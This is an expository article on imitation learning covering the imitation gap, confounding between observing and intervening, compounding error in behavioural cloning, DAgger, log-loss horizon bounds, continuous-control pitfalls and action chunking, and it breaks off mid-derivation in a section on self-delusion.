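# Imitation learning and the gap between observing an action and performing it

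## What imitation learning is and what a recording leaves out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns to behave from records of how a demonstrator behaved. The demonstrator may be a person, an animal or another program, and the agent that learns is called the imitator. The imitator is in much the same position as a learner driver who has spent many hours in the passenger seat, watching a good driver take hundreds of junctions correctly, and now sits behind the wheel for the first time. She knows a lot about what good driving looks like, but nothing yet about what the car does when she presses the pedals.

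People tend to overrate what they gain by watching. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 participants. The more people watched a performance without practising it, the more they believed they could do it too, but their ability at darts, the moonwalk or an online game did not improve. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, one non-instructional video of a pilot landing a plane made viewers more confident that they could land one themselves. However, the systematic review *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* found 14 studies that compared pupils who observed a model with pupils who did not, and observation improved motor skills in 11 of them. Pupils in a sports lesson presumably go on to try the movement, which may largely explain why they improved when Kardas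 and O'Brien's participants did not.

### States, policies and the imitation gap

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of every car, the road surface and the traffic lights. The agent takes an action $a$, such as braking or turning the wheel a few degrees. The next state depends only on $s$ and $a$, possibly with some randomness. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from the start of the task to its end produces a trajectory, $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H$, and the number of steps $H$ is the horizon. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the demonstrator, with or without the actions. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns each step a number according to how well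 it served the task.

The performance of a policy is the total reward it can expect over the horizon:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the imitation gap as the demonstrator's performance minus the imitator's, $J(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}) - J(\pi_{\text{imitator}})$. Suppose a drive lasts 600 seconds and earns one point for each second spent in lane at a legal speed. If the demonstrator averages 590 points and the imitator averages 520, the gap is 70 points.

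The gap compares results, so an imitator that steers quite differently from the demonstrator but scores as well has a gap of zero. A gap of zero doesn't imply good driving, since the demonstrator may drive badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the demonstrator's policy can be any policy, including one that isn't optimal. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, use "teacher" instead of the customary "expert" because the recorded behaviour may show no expertise.

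The reward defines the gap, but the imitator never observes the reward and so cannot measure the gap. Swamy and colleagues propose matching the demonstrator on many quantities at once. If the imitator's average agrees with the demonstrator's for every function in some class, and the true reward belongs to that class, then the two must perform equally well, even if the imitator never learns which function is the reward. For example, a learner driver who matches the demonstrator's average speed, distance from the kerb and rate of hard braking will also match him on any score that is a weighted sum of those three. The most common method, behavioural cloning, is simpler and uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's recorded action from the situation in which he took it.

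### Full and partial observability

The agent described so far sees the whole state. Real drivers and robots receive only an observation, the part of the state that reaches their eyes or sensors. The state is fully observable if the observation contains everything relevant to the decision, and partially observable otherwise. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, treats partial observability as normal for physical agents because, for example, an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

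For imitation, what matters most is how the two parties' views compare. *RAIL* (2026), which concerns training a "student" policy from a "teacher" policy that may observe more, gives a sufficient condition for a gap of zero. Write $o_D$ and $o_I$ for what the demonstrator and the imitator observe. The condition is

$$a_D \perp o_D \mid o_I,$$

meaning that once we know what the imitator observes, the demonstrator's own observation tells us nothing further about his action. When the condition fails, some situations that look identical to the imitator lead the demonstrator to act differently. More data of the same kind will not separate them, and *RAIL* accordingly calls the resulting gap irreducible.

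Identical cameras do not guarantee the condition either, because people act on what they remember. A driver who passed a cyclist ten seconds ago leaves extra room when he turns, though nothing in the current view shows why. An imitator might infer the reason if it receives the whole history of the drive, but it could not do so from single frames.

### Observing a value and setting it

Hidden information causes a particular problem once the imitator starts to act, which a barometer can illustrate. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain. Air pressure moves the needle and also affects the weather, which makes it a confounder, a hidden influence on both of the things we are trying to relate. We can normally learn about the pressure from the needle, but not when we push it, because our finger has then replaced the pressure as the cause of the reading.

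Suppose the barometer is accurate, pressure is low on 30% of days, and it rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect rain with probability 0.8, but someone who pushes the needle down should expect it with probability $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$, the same as if he had left the barometer alone.

The notation for the two cases is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that we observe $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ given that we set $x$ from outside. With $\theta$ for the hidden influence,

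$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, \theta), \qquad P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(y \mid x, \theta).$$

The two sums differ only in their weights, which shift on the left because $x$ counts as evidence about $\theta$, but stay fixed on the right. Setting $x$, as on the right, is an intervention. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) requires that an intervention force a value on the variable and so remove the influence of its usual causes, be statistically independent of anything else that causes the outcome, and not affect the outcome by some other route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action.

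People can distinguish between observing an event and causing it without having intervened themselves. Waldmann and Hagmayer showed participants purely observational data and asked what would follow if an event occurred on its own, or if someone brought it about. In one scenario, substance A in an animal's blood was high half of the time and raised substances B and C, and C raised substance D. Someone who observes that B is high can be sure that D is high too, but someone who raises B with an injection should put the chance that D is high at one half. Across four experiments, people's predictions differed between observing and manipulating in the way the causal structure required. But the experimenters had told them that structure at the outset. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that computing the effect of an intervention requires knowing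 the causal structure, and a table of recorded situations and actions does not supply it.

### Ortega's question

Pedro Ortega, who co-wrote that paper, later described the problem of imitation as follows. An observer sees Y change when somebody else manipulates X, and must answer "what will happen to Y when I manipulate X?" *How to translate third-person into first-person?* (Ortega, 2024) explains why the answer may not be "the same thing". The demonstrator chose X because of what he knew about the world and what he wanted, and those reasons may also affect Y. An imitator who copies X without them may therefore get a different result, just as pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the air pressure.

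Take a driver who changes lanes only when his mirror shows a gap, and a dashboard camera that faces forward. In the footage every lane change ends well. An imitator that learns from the footage will predict, correctly, that the demonstrator's next lane change will end well too. If a gap is there 60% of the time and the imitator changes lanes without reference to the mirror, its own lane changes end well 60% of the time. (To conclude that there must be a gap, since one is changing lanes, is the error known as self-delusion.)

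This problem doesn't arise if the imitator also has the mirror. Ortega shows that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction when the observed context determines the hidden influence. Watching a demonstration is then, in his phrase, "like acting oneself". He adds that most of the imitation learning literature tacitly assumes this condition holds.

Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training an agent to act, largely avoids the question because the agent's data already consist of its own interventions. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. Ortega compares this to operant conditioning in animals, which also depends on the consequences of the learner's own behaviour. In pure imitation learning, the agent receives no rewards. Gavenski and colleagues note that even when an imitator practises in the environment,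 imitation learning methods ignore the rewards and keep only the states and actions.

People accept the harder inference mostly because learning from rewards can take more effort and carry more risk. Foster and colleagues point out that showing a robot how to grasp is simple, while writing down a reward function that produces grasping can be hard, and that imitation spares the agent the need to explore. Exploration can be dangerous, for example when a car has to learn its braking distance. Engineers often combine the two methods, and Gao and colleagues describe policies that are first trained by imitation and then refined with rewards.

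### Five omissions

A recording of good driving leaves out at least five things that the learner will need.

A recording leaves out the situations that the demonstrator never entered. A good driver seldom puts a wheel on the verge, so hundreds of hours of recorded driving may never show how to steer back onto the road. Gao and colleagues report that robot demonstrations also rarely cover the failures and recoveries that a trained policy encounters. Recording more footage is a weak remedy, since in the work they review, more demonstrations in the same setting brought diminishing returns, while a wider range of environments and objects kept improving generalisation. The omission matters because the imitator's small mistakes lead it into these unrecorded situations, where it makes more mistakes, a process called compounding error.

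A recording also leaves out facts that only the demonstrator knew. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) lists some of what a driver's speed depends on: the speed limit, the weather, the brake light of the car in front, and the traffic. A data set may lack any of these. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) notes that human drivers react to horns and screeching tyres, which a self-driving car can't detect if it relies on cameras or lidar (which measures distance by laser). The imitator can still succeed, provided that something it does observe can stand in for what it doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, the human looks forward and hears the horns, while the imitator can't hear them but can see the cars behind and to the side, and that view is enough.

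A recording also leaves out the motor command behind the movement. A passenger sees the car slow down but not how hard the driver pressed the brake. Gavenski and colleagues distinguish demonstrations that include the action from observations alone, which are pairs of successive states $(s_i, s_{i+1})$. They note that data with actions is uncommon outside the laboratory and costly to make. Video of people is the extreme case. It shows contact, motion and the order of steps but, as Gao and colleagues put it, contains no commands that a robot could execute. Even a perfect record of the person's muscle activity would not show which command produces the corresponding movement in a different body.

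A recording also leaves out the goal. A driver who slows down on a residential street may be obeying a limit, saving fuel or looking for a house number, and what he would do on the next street depends on which. In the standard formulation, the data are trajectories without the reward, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer it from the behaviour. Someone who copies the movements without knowing the goal also can't check whether they worked. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that can successfully complete every motion of washing a cup and still leave it dirty.

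Last, a recording shows only what happened when the demonstrator acted, so it does not mark which actions are safe for a less able agent. The demonstrator may take a wet bend at 80 kilometres an hour because he can catch a skid. If the car does not skid during the recording, the footage contains no sign that his speed depended on that ability. Gao and colleagues observe that a motion feasible for one robot arm may be impossible for another, and that a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot in a state from which the original plan cannot continue. In people, the overconfidence described earlier adds to the risk. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Watching Others Makes People Overconfident in their Own Abilities*, Kardas warns that watching could lead people to "attempt skills that they might not be ready or able to perform themselves".

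## Copying recorded actions, and how small errors grow

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator would do, and the imitator does whatever the policy predicts. The training does not take into account what happens once the imitator acts.

The loss is the number that training minimises. The simplest loss counts mistakes. For $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, it is the share of recorded steps at which the policy would have chosen a different action:

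$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}.$$

In practice most people use the logarithmic loss, or log loss, which suits policies that give probabilities:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}.$$

A policy adds about 0.1 to this sum if it gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, engineers can instead minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values.

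Foster and colleagues trace the squared-error version to Dean Pomerleau, who in the late 1980s trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle along a road from camera images. ALVINN's recordings contained no recoveries from error, the first of the omissions described above. Pomerleau synthesised the missing views by shifting the camera images so that the vehicle appeared off-centre, and paired each shifted image with the steering that would bring it back. This works well for a road, where simple geometry gives both the shifted image and the right correction. It is much harder to synthesise what a robot would see after knocking over a cup, or what a person would do next.

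### Why errors can cost the square of the horizon

Suppose a robot walks a cliff path of 1,000 steps and earns one point for each step it completes on the path. At each step it copies the demonstrator's action correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps. A wrong step drops it onto a ledge, and it earns nothing from then on. The number of points it can expect is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000} 0.999^{t} \approx 632,$$

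so it loses about 368. If a wrong step costs only the point for that step, the same robot with the same error rate loses $1000 \times 0.001 = 1$ point.

On a path of 100 steps, the robot loses about 4.9 points if it can't recover from its first error and 0.1 if each error affects only one step. Making the path ten times as long multiplies the first loss by about 75 and the second by 10.

The general argument is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator visits, and suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Over $H$ steps the expected number of errors is $\varepsilon H$, so the chance of making at least one is at most $\varepsilon H$. If the imitator makes no error, it does exactly what the demonstrator would have done and loses nothing. If it makes one, it loses at most everything, which is $H$ points when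 each step earns up to one. The imitation gap is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon H \times H = \varepsilon H^2.$$

This estimate is crude (it gives 1,000 points for the cliff path, where the true figure is 368), but growth with the square of $H$ does occur. Foster and colleagues credit Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell with showing in 2010 that it can happen in a task with only three states.

A low $\varepsilon$ means that the imitator rarely errs in situations the demonstrator visits, but it may still err often in others. The imitator can therefore perform well on held-out recordings and poorly on the road.

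### DAgger and recoverability

The robot on the ledge may be stuck because there is no way up. Or there may be a ladder that it never learned to use because the demonstrator never fell. More data can help only in the second case, and only if it covers the ledge.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon designed a method in 2011 to collect such data. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and it works as follows:

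1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it reaches, including those its errors lead to.
3. Ask the demonstrator what he would have done in each of these situations.
4. Add his answers to the data set and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that performs best.

In step 3, the demonstrator only supplies the correct action and doesn't take over the controls. The imitator's own action determines what happens next. The drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer in every round, and some later methods let the imitator decide when to ask.

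How much DAgger can gain depends on how bad a single error is for someone who knows how to recover. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the demonstrator acts from then on. The recoverability parameter is

$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\,\big[\,Q(s, a_D) - Q(s, a)\,\big]_+ ,$$

where $a_D$ is the action the demonstrator would take in $s$ and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over. A small $\mu$ means that errors are easy to recover from.

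If the ledge has no exit, $\mu$ is about 1,000 and DAgger cannot help. If it has a ladder that the demonstrator can climb at once, $\mu$ is about 1. Behavioural cloning may still lose 368 points with the ladder there, because no recording shows it. DAgger would record the robot on the ledge, obtain the demonstrator's instruction to climb, and reduce the loss to roughly $\mu \varepsilon H = 1$ point. In general, DAgger's bound on the loss grows with $\mu H$, while the classical bound for behavioural cloning grows with $H^2$.

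### How log loss removes the horizon penalty

For over a decade, this comparison made behavioural cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that much of this disadvantage disappears under certain assumptions.

The quadratic argument holds the error rate $\varepsilon$ fixed as $H$ grows, but longer demonstrations also contain more evidence. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the demonstrator only in situations that come up at random, once in a thousand steps. On a walk of 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once. A demonstration of that length has the same chance of containing such a situation and showing that the policy is wrong. For 100 steps, both chances are about 10%. As the task gets longer, the policy does more harm, but each demonstration is also more likely to rule it out, and the two effects cancel. The chance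 that ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps all fail to rule it out is about one in 22,000.

The two chances are equal because the imitator and the demonstrator follow the same trajectory until they first disagree. An error measured over whole demonstrations therefore applies to the imitator's own run without an extra factor of $H$.

Log loss is the natural way to use this fact. The log loss summed over a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would have chosen every one of the recorded actions. Minimising it amounts to finding the policy that makes the whole recorded trajectories most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

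$$J(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}) - J(\pi_{\text{imitator}}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy class, meaning the set of policies that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ is their number, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. $H$ does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the gap is at most 1.4% of $R$ with 95% confidence, whether the task takes a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. If each step can earn one point then $R = H$, and the guaranteed gap grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

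A loss that counts mistakes would work as well as log loss if every candidate policy were deterministic and training found one that made no mistakes. But neural network training usually doesn't reach a perfect fit. The remaining error can bring back the factor of $H$ for the counting loss, while for log loss it only adds a term that doesn't depend on $H$.

The result rests on several assumptions:

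- The policy class must contain the demonstrator's policy, which researchers call realisability.
- The policy must use the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the quadratic penalty returns.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic. If he sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the gap shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the worst case, with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with $H^2$ for every method, including those that query the demonstrator.

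When realisability holds and parameters are shared across steps, there are policy classes for which querying the expert cannot improve on log loss. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and $\mu = 1$ in which every method, with or without queries, has a gap of at least a constant times $H/n$. They consider this an important qualification of the case for DAgger, because nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps.

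Foster and colleagues also give examples where querying helps. When the policy has a separate rule for each step, DAgger replaces $R$ in the guarantee with the smaller $\mu$. In another example, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. An imitator with only recordings has to learn the whole pattern, which may take a very large number of demonstrations. One that can query gets the first action wrong but learns the correction, and performs as well as the demonstrator after a few episodes. Having the demonstrator report how much worse the other actions would have been can also help, but only when the imitator chooses the situations. In one task, a particular state reveals which of two policies the demonstrator follows. Neither the demonstrator nor DAgger ever goes there, but an imitator that does so on purpose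 can identify the policy almost at once. Foster and colleagues admit that some of these constructions are "somewhat contrived".

Their main experiments used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward for walking to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game that the policy plays from the screen image. In both, the demonstrator was a trained network. The imitator had the same architecture but started from random weights, so realisability held by design. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total stayed at about 1. The gap in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

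In two other tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. For a fixed number of demonstrations, it grew clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and slightly when a toy car had to avoid obstacles on a grid. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer, so that $\log|\Pi|$ has to grow too. They show that the size of the demonstrator's network weights rose steeply with the horizon for the brackets and only mildly for the car. That fits the theory, but weight size is an indirect measure of how hard a policy is to learn. Longer tasks are often more complicated as well, so the flat curves of Walker2d and BeamRider are probably the favourable case.

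### When the policy class cannot represent the demonstrator

Most imitators do not share their demonstrator's architecture. A camera-guided robot, for example, probably cannot represent a person's policy exactly. This limitation, which statisticians call misspecification, can bring back the horizon penalty even with log loss and unlimited data.

Suppose only two policies are available for the cliff path of 1,000 steps. Policy A copies the demonstrator perfectly on 9,999 days out of 10,000, but on the remaining day it gives each correct action a probability of only one half. Policy B gives the correct action a probability of 0.99995 at every step. A's log loss averages about 0.07 per demonstration and B's averages 0.05, so training selects B. But B takes at least one wrong step on nearly 5% of days, while A does so on at most one day in 10,000. Log loss gives A's one bad day more weight than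 B's small chance of error at every step. On a path of 100 steps, training would still select B, but B would go wrong on only 0.5% of days.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the best available policy is at distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, minimizing log loss may produce one at a distance of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. Distance here means the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole trajectories that two policies produce.

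The data contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that one known estimator always finds a policy within a constant factor of the best one, but it requires solving a minimisation and a maximisation at the same time, which is impractical for large models. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as methods that query the demonstrator do, must lose a factor proportional to $H$ in the worst case. For a simple class of linear models, they also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better. When there are only two possible actions, extra computation can reduce the factor from $H$ to $H/K$ for any constant $K$.

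*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports the corresponding experiment. The demonstrators controlled a simulated walker, dog and humanoid with full access to the simulator's state. The imitators received only the last three camera frames, which may not determine the state, so they probably could not represent the demonstrator's policy, a problem called misspecification. Over horizons of 50 to 450 steps, the gap between imitator and demonstrator grew strongly with the horizon for behavioural cloning and less strongly for DAgger. Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat curves of Foster and colleagues, and say the two results suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of data.

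The two sets of experiments only suggest this, because they differ in other ways. Song and colleagues trained with squared error, and they divided the gap by the average error in predicting actions, which Foster and colleagues did not do. The loss is perhaps the lesser worry, since squared error and log loss performed about equally well in Walker2d. An experiment that varied only what the imitator can represent, with the same task and loss, would be more convincing. Still, the theory predicts the pattern. Either way, if a cloned policy gets worse on longer tasks, it's worth checking whether it could represent the demonstrator before recording more demonstrations.

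### Small errors in continuous movement

The argument for log loss depends on the imitator choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is possible when there are nine buttons to choose from, but practically impossible with a steering angle or a motor torque, where the imitator will be slightly off at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of learning a curve of limited slope from $n$ exact samples. A learner can get within about $1/n$ of the curve but, in the worst case, never hit the exact value at a new point, so a measure that counts only exact matches would score it as having learned nothing.

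What matters for continuous actions is the size of the errors and what the physical system does with them. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, while a broom balanced on a palm tips further and further. Control engineers call the ball's behaviour stable. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. If two copies of a system start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$, then

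$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1 - x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k - u_k'\|, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

Small errors can grow quickly even in a stable system. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. From $n$ demonstrations, an imitator can learn to match the demonstrator's actions to within an error $\varepsilon_n$ on the demonstrator's trajectories. Yet for at least one task in the family, the imitator's error when it acts by itself for $H$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^H \varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200. The bound applies to "simple" policies, which react smoothly to the current state and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state.

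Suppose a robot's deviation from its path, $x$, halves at each step if the robot does nothing. The robot's wiring is either A, for which $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, or B, for which $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - u_t$, where $u_t$ is the robot's action. The demonstrator corrects with $u = -0.7x$ for wiring A and $u = +0.7x$ for wiring B, so the deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step in both cases. But if the imitator applies A's correction to a robot with wiring B, the deviation is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and grows nearly forty-fold in 20 steps. Demonstrations that stay close to the path may not show which wiring the robot has.

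Doing nothing would be safe with either wiring. But the actual proof uses systems with at least two dimensions, where an imitator that did nothing would visibly fail to match the demonstrations, so it has to choose some correction. Simchowitz and colleagues also ran several policies on their difficult system. Ordinary behavioural cloning with squared error did badly over time. Sending no command produced larger errors at first but did better in the end than every learned policy.

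This bound holds whatever the training method, including adversarial methods and methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, as long as the imitator cannot practise in the environment. An imitator that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. More complicated policies can also avoid it, such as those that react abruptly, depend on more than the current state, or have randomness that varies from state to state.

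Simchowitz and colleagues prove, however, that if the system itself may be unstable, like the broom, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for every method that learns only from recordings, whatever kind of policy it uses. The remedy therefore has to come from the data. Plain behavioural cloning works with limited compounding error if the demonstrator's trajectories are spread widely enough around the usual path and he keeps the system under control throughout.

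These bounds describe the worst task in a family, and an ordinary robot's task may be far from the worst. Foster and colleagues found no error growth over 500 steps in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The bounds rule out a general guarantee for continuous control, but an engineer cannot use them to predict whether a particular machine will drift.

Demonstrators can deliberately record a wider range of trajectories. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses noise injection, in which a program adds a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's actions before the machine carries it out. The data set stores the action the demonstrator intended, without the disturbance. The disturbances keep pushing the machine slightly off course, so the recordings show how the demonstrator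 brings it back. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose, but noise injection records real recoveries.

Zhang and colleagues prove that noise injection prevents errors from growing exponentially even in an unstable system, provided that the system responds smoothly and the demonstrator can keep it stable. They record the action the demonstrator intended, because recording the disturbed action would add error to the training data. They also leave some demonstrations undisturbed, because disturbing all of them would pull the imitator away from the undisturbed path. The method needs only one round of data collection. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it performed as well as more elaborate methods that return to the demonstrator repeatedly.

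### Why committing to several actions helps

Most robots trained by imitation today use action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from a single observation, and the robot carries out part or all of the chunk before the policy receives a new observation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, report that leading systems act for as long as half a second to a second without a new observation. During that time, the robot cannot respond if an object slips. It is surprising that chunking helps, because in reinforcement learning and other kinds of robot control, replanning as often as possible usually works best.

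Zhang and colleagues explain this by stability. A system that is stable when left alone damps a deviation while the chunk runs. In the wiring example, the deviation grew because the imitator responded wrongly at every step to a deviation that its previous response had just enlarged. Suppose the imitator still assumes wiring A when the robot has wiring B, but now plans four corrections at once and carries them out without checking the deviation in between. The deviation goes from $x$ to $1.2x$, then to $0.46x$, $0.26x$ and $0.12x$. Over four steps it falls to about an eighth of its original size instead of doubling.

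Their theorem generalises this. In a stable system, a long enough chunk keeps the imitator's total error within a constant factor of its error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. Chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The robot has to carry out the chunk without replanning; predicting several actions is not enough. The theorem doesn't cover unstable systems, but many robot arms have a fast low-level controller that tracks the commanded position, so the system the policy commands is stable. In a simulated task of hanging a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, even though the policy received the full state.

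Two papers from August 2026 give more weight to how people demonstrate tasks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did. If people reacted only to the current image, an older one should not predict better. People seem to act on what they saw a moment ago, which a policy that uses only the latest image cannot take into account.

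Lazzati and colleagues then tested whether the robot needed to commit to a sequence of actions. They built a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Averaged over the 90 tasks, it succeeded at least as often as action chunking, so on this benchmark the robot gained nothing from committing to a sequence, and using older observations was enough. They accept that chunking reduces compounding error, but argue that a delay often reduces it sufficiently too.

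In other settings, the delay did not explain the whole benefit, and they propose another cause. A policy that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages, so it resembles an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel. When they ran a chunking policy with a randomly chosen delay at each step, it matched ordinary chunking in simulation and on real robots. An explicit ensemble of delayed policies did even better in many cases.

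Zeng and colleagues also focused on the demonstrator, but varied its memory directly. In simulation, they trained some imitators on automated demonstrators that reacted only to the current state, and others on demonstrators that also depended on the past. The imitators saw the last two frames and learned from at least 200 demonstrations. When the demonstrator had no memory, replanning at every step worked best, and committing to longer sequences of actions mostly reduced success. On a furniture assembly task, they used a variant of DAgger to reduce compounding error, which changed the best sequence length much less than changing the demonstrator did. Imitators that saw a long enough history of observations no longer benefited from committing to a sequence, and those that replanned most often performed best.

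This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who found on the tool-hanging task that longer commitments helped even when the demonstrator had no memory. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training set may have been small enough to increase the imitator's errors, so that there was more error to compound. Or, because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, filtering out its failures may have left demonstrations that did depend on the past.

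The explanation from small data sets seems plausible, and it means both sides could be right. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 or 100 demonstrations of a difficult task, where errors are large and damping them is valuable. With more demonstrations the errors shrink, and the remaining problem is mostly that the imitator lacks the demonstrator's memory. The experiments of August 2026 are more relevant to robots that learn from large collections of human demonstrations, and they favour giving the robot a longer memory over having it carry out actions without checking new observations. Chunking can still be reasonable where data are scarce or where the policy can process only a frame or two.

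## When the demonstrator knows something the imitator does not

A longer memory helps an imitator when the demonstrator acted on something the imitator cannot see, because the history of a task often contains clues about it. But the history also contains the imitator's own actions, and an imitator trained on recordings tends to treat those as clues too.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down for ice they cannot see because they have heard the weather forecast. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of their driving does not have the forecast. In the recordings, a fast car is good evidence of a dry road, so when the self-driving car is going fast, it may infer from its own speed that there is no ice and keep going fast.

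Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Their argument has three premises:

1. The demonstrator's choices depended on a hidden fact.
2. The imitator cannot see that fact.
3. The imitator reads its own past choices as if the demonstrator had made them.

If all three hold, the imitator changes its beliefs about the hidden fact because of its own choices, even though it knew nothing about that fact when it made them. It then bases its next choice on the false belief.

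The third premise sounds like a blunder that no engineer would make on purpose, but behavioural cloning with a memory produces it by default. Training fits the probability of the next action given all earlier actions and observations, and in the recordings every earlier action is the demonstrator's. When the imitator runs, its own actions go into the same places in the input, with nothing to mark the difference. (Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command so that it does not mistake the body's own movements for outside events. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.)

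### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Somebody tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and he opens that box. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box he opens.

Someone who watches him open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(\theta{=}1)\,P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(a{=}1 \mid \theta')} = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1.$$

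Now the imitator plays without being told anything. In the recordings the demonstrator opened each box half the time, so the imitator picks one at random, say box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it gets a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have gotten the same probability for box 2.

The mistake is in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the demonstrator chose. The imitator chose by some other rule, $Q(a)$, which is the same wherever the prize is. Putting $Q(a)$ in its place gives

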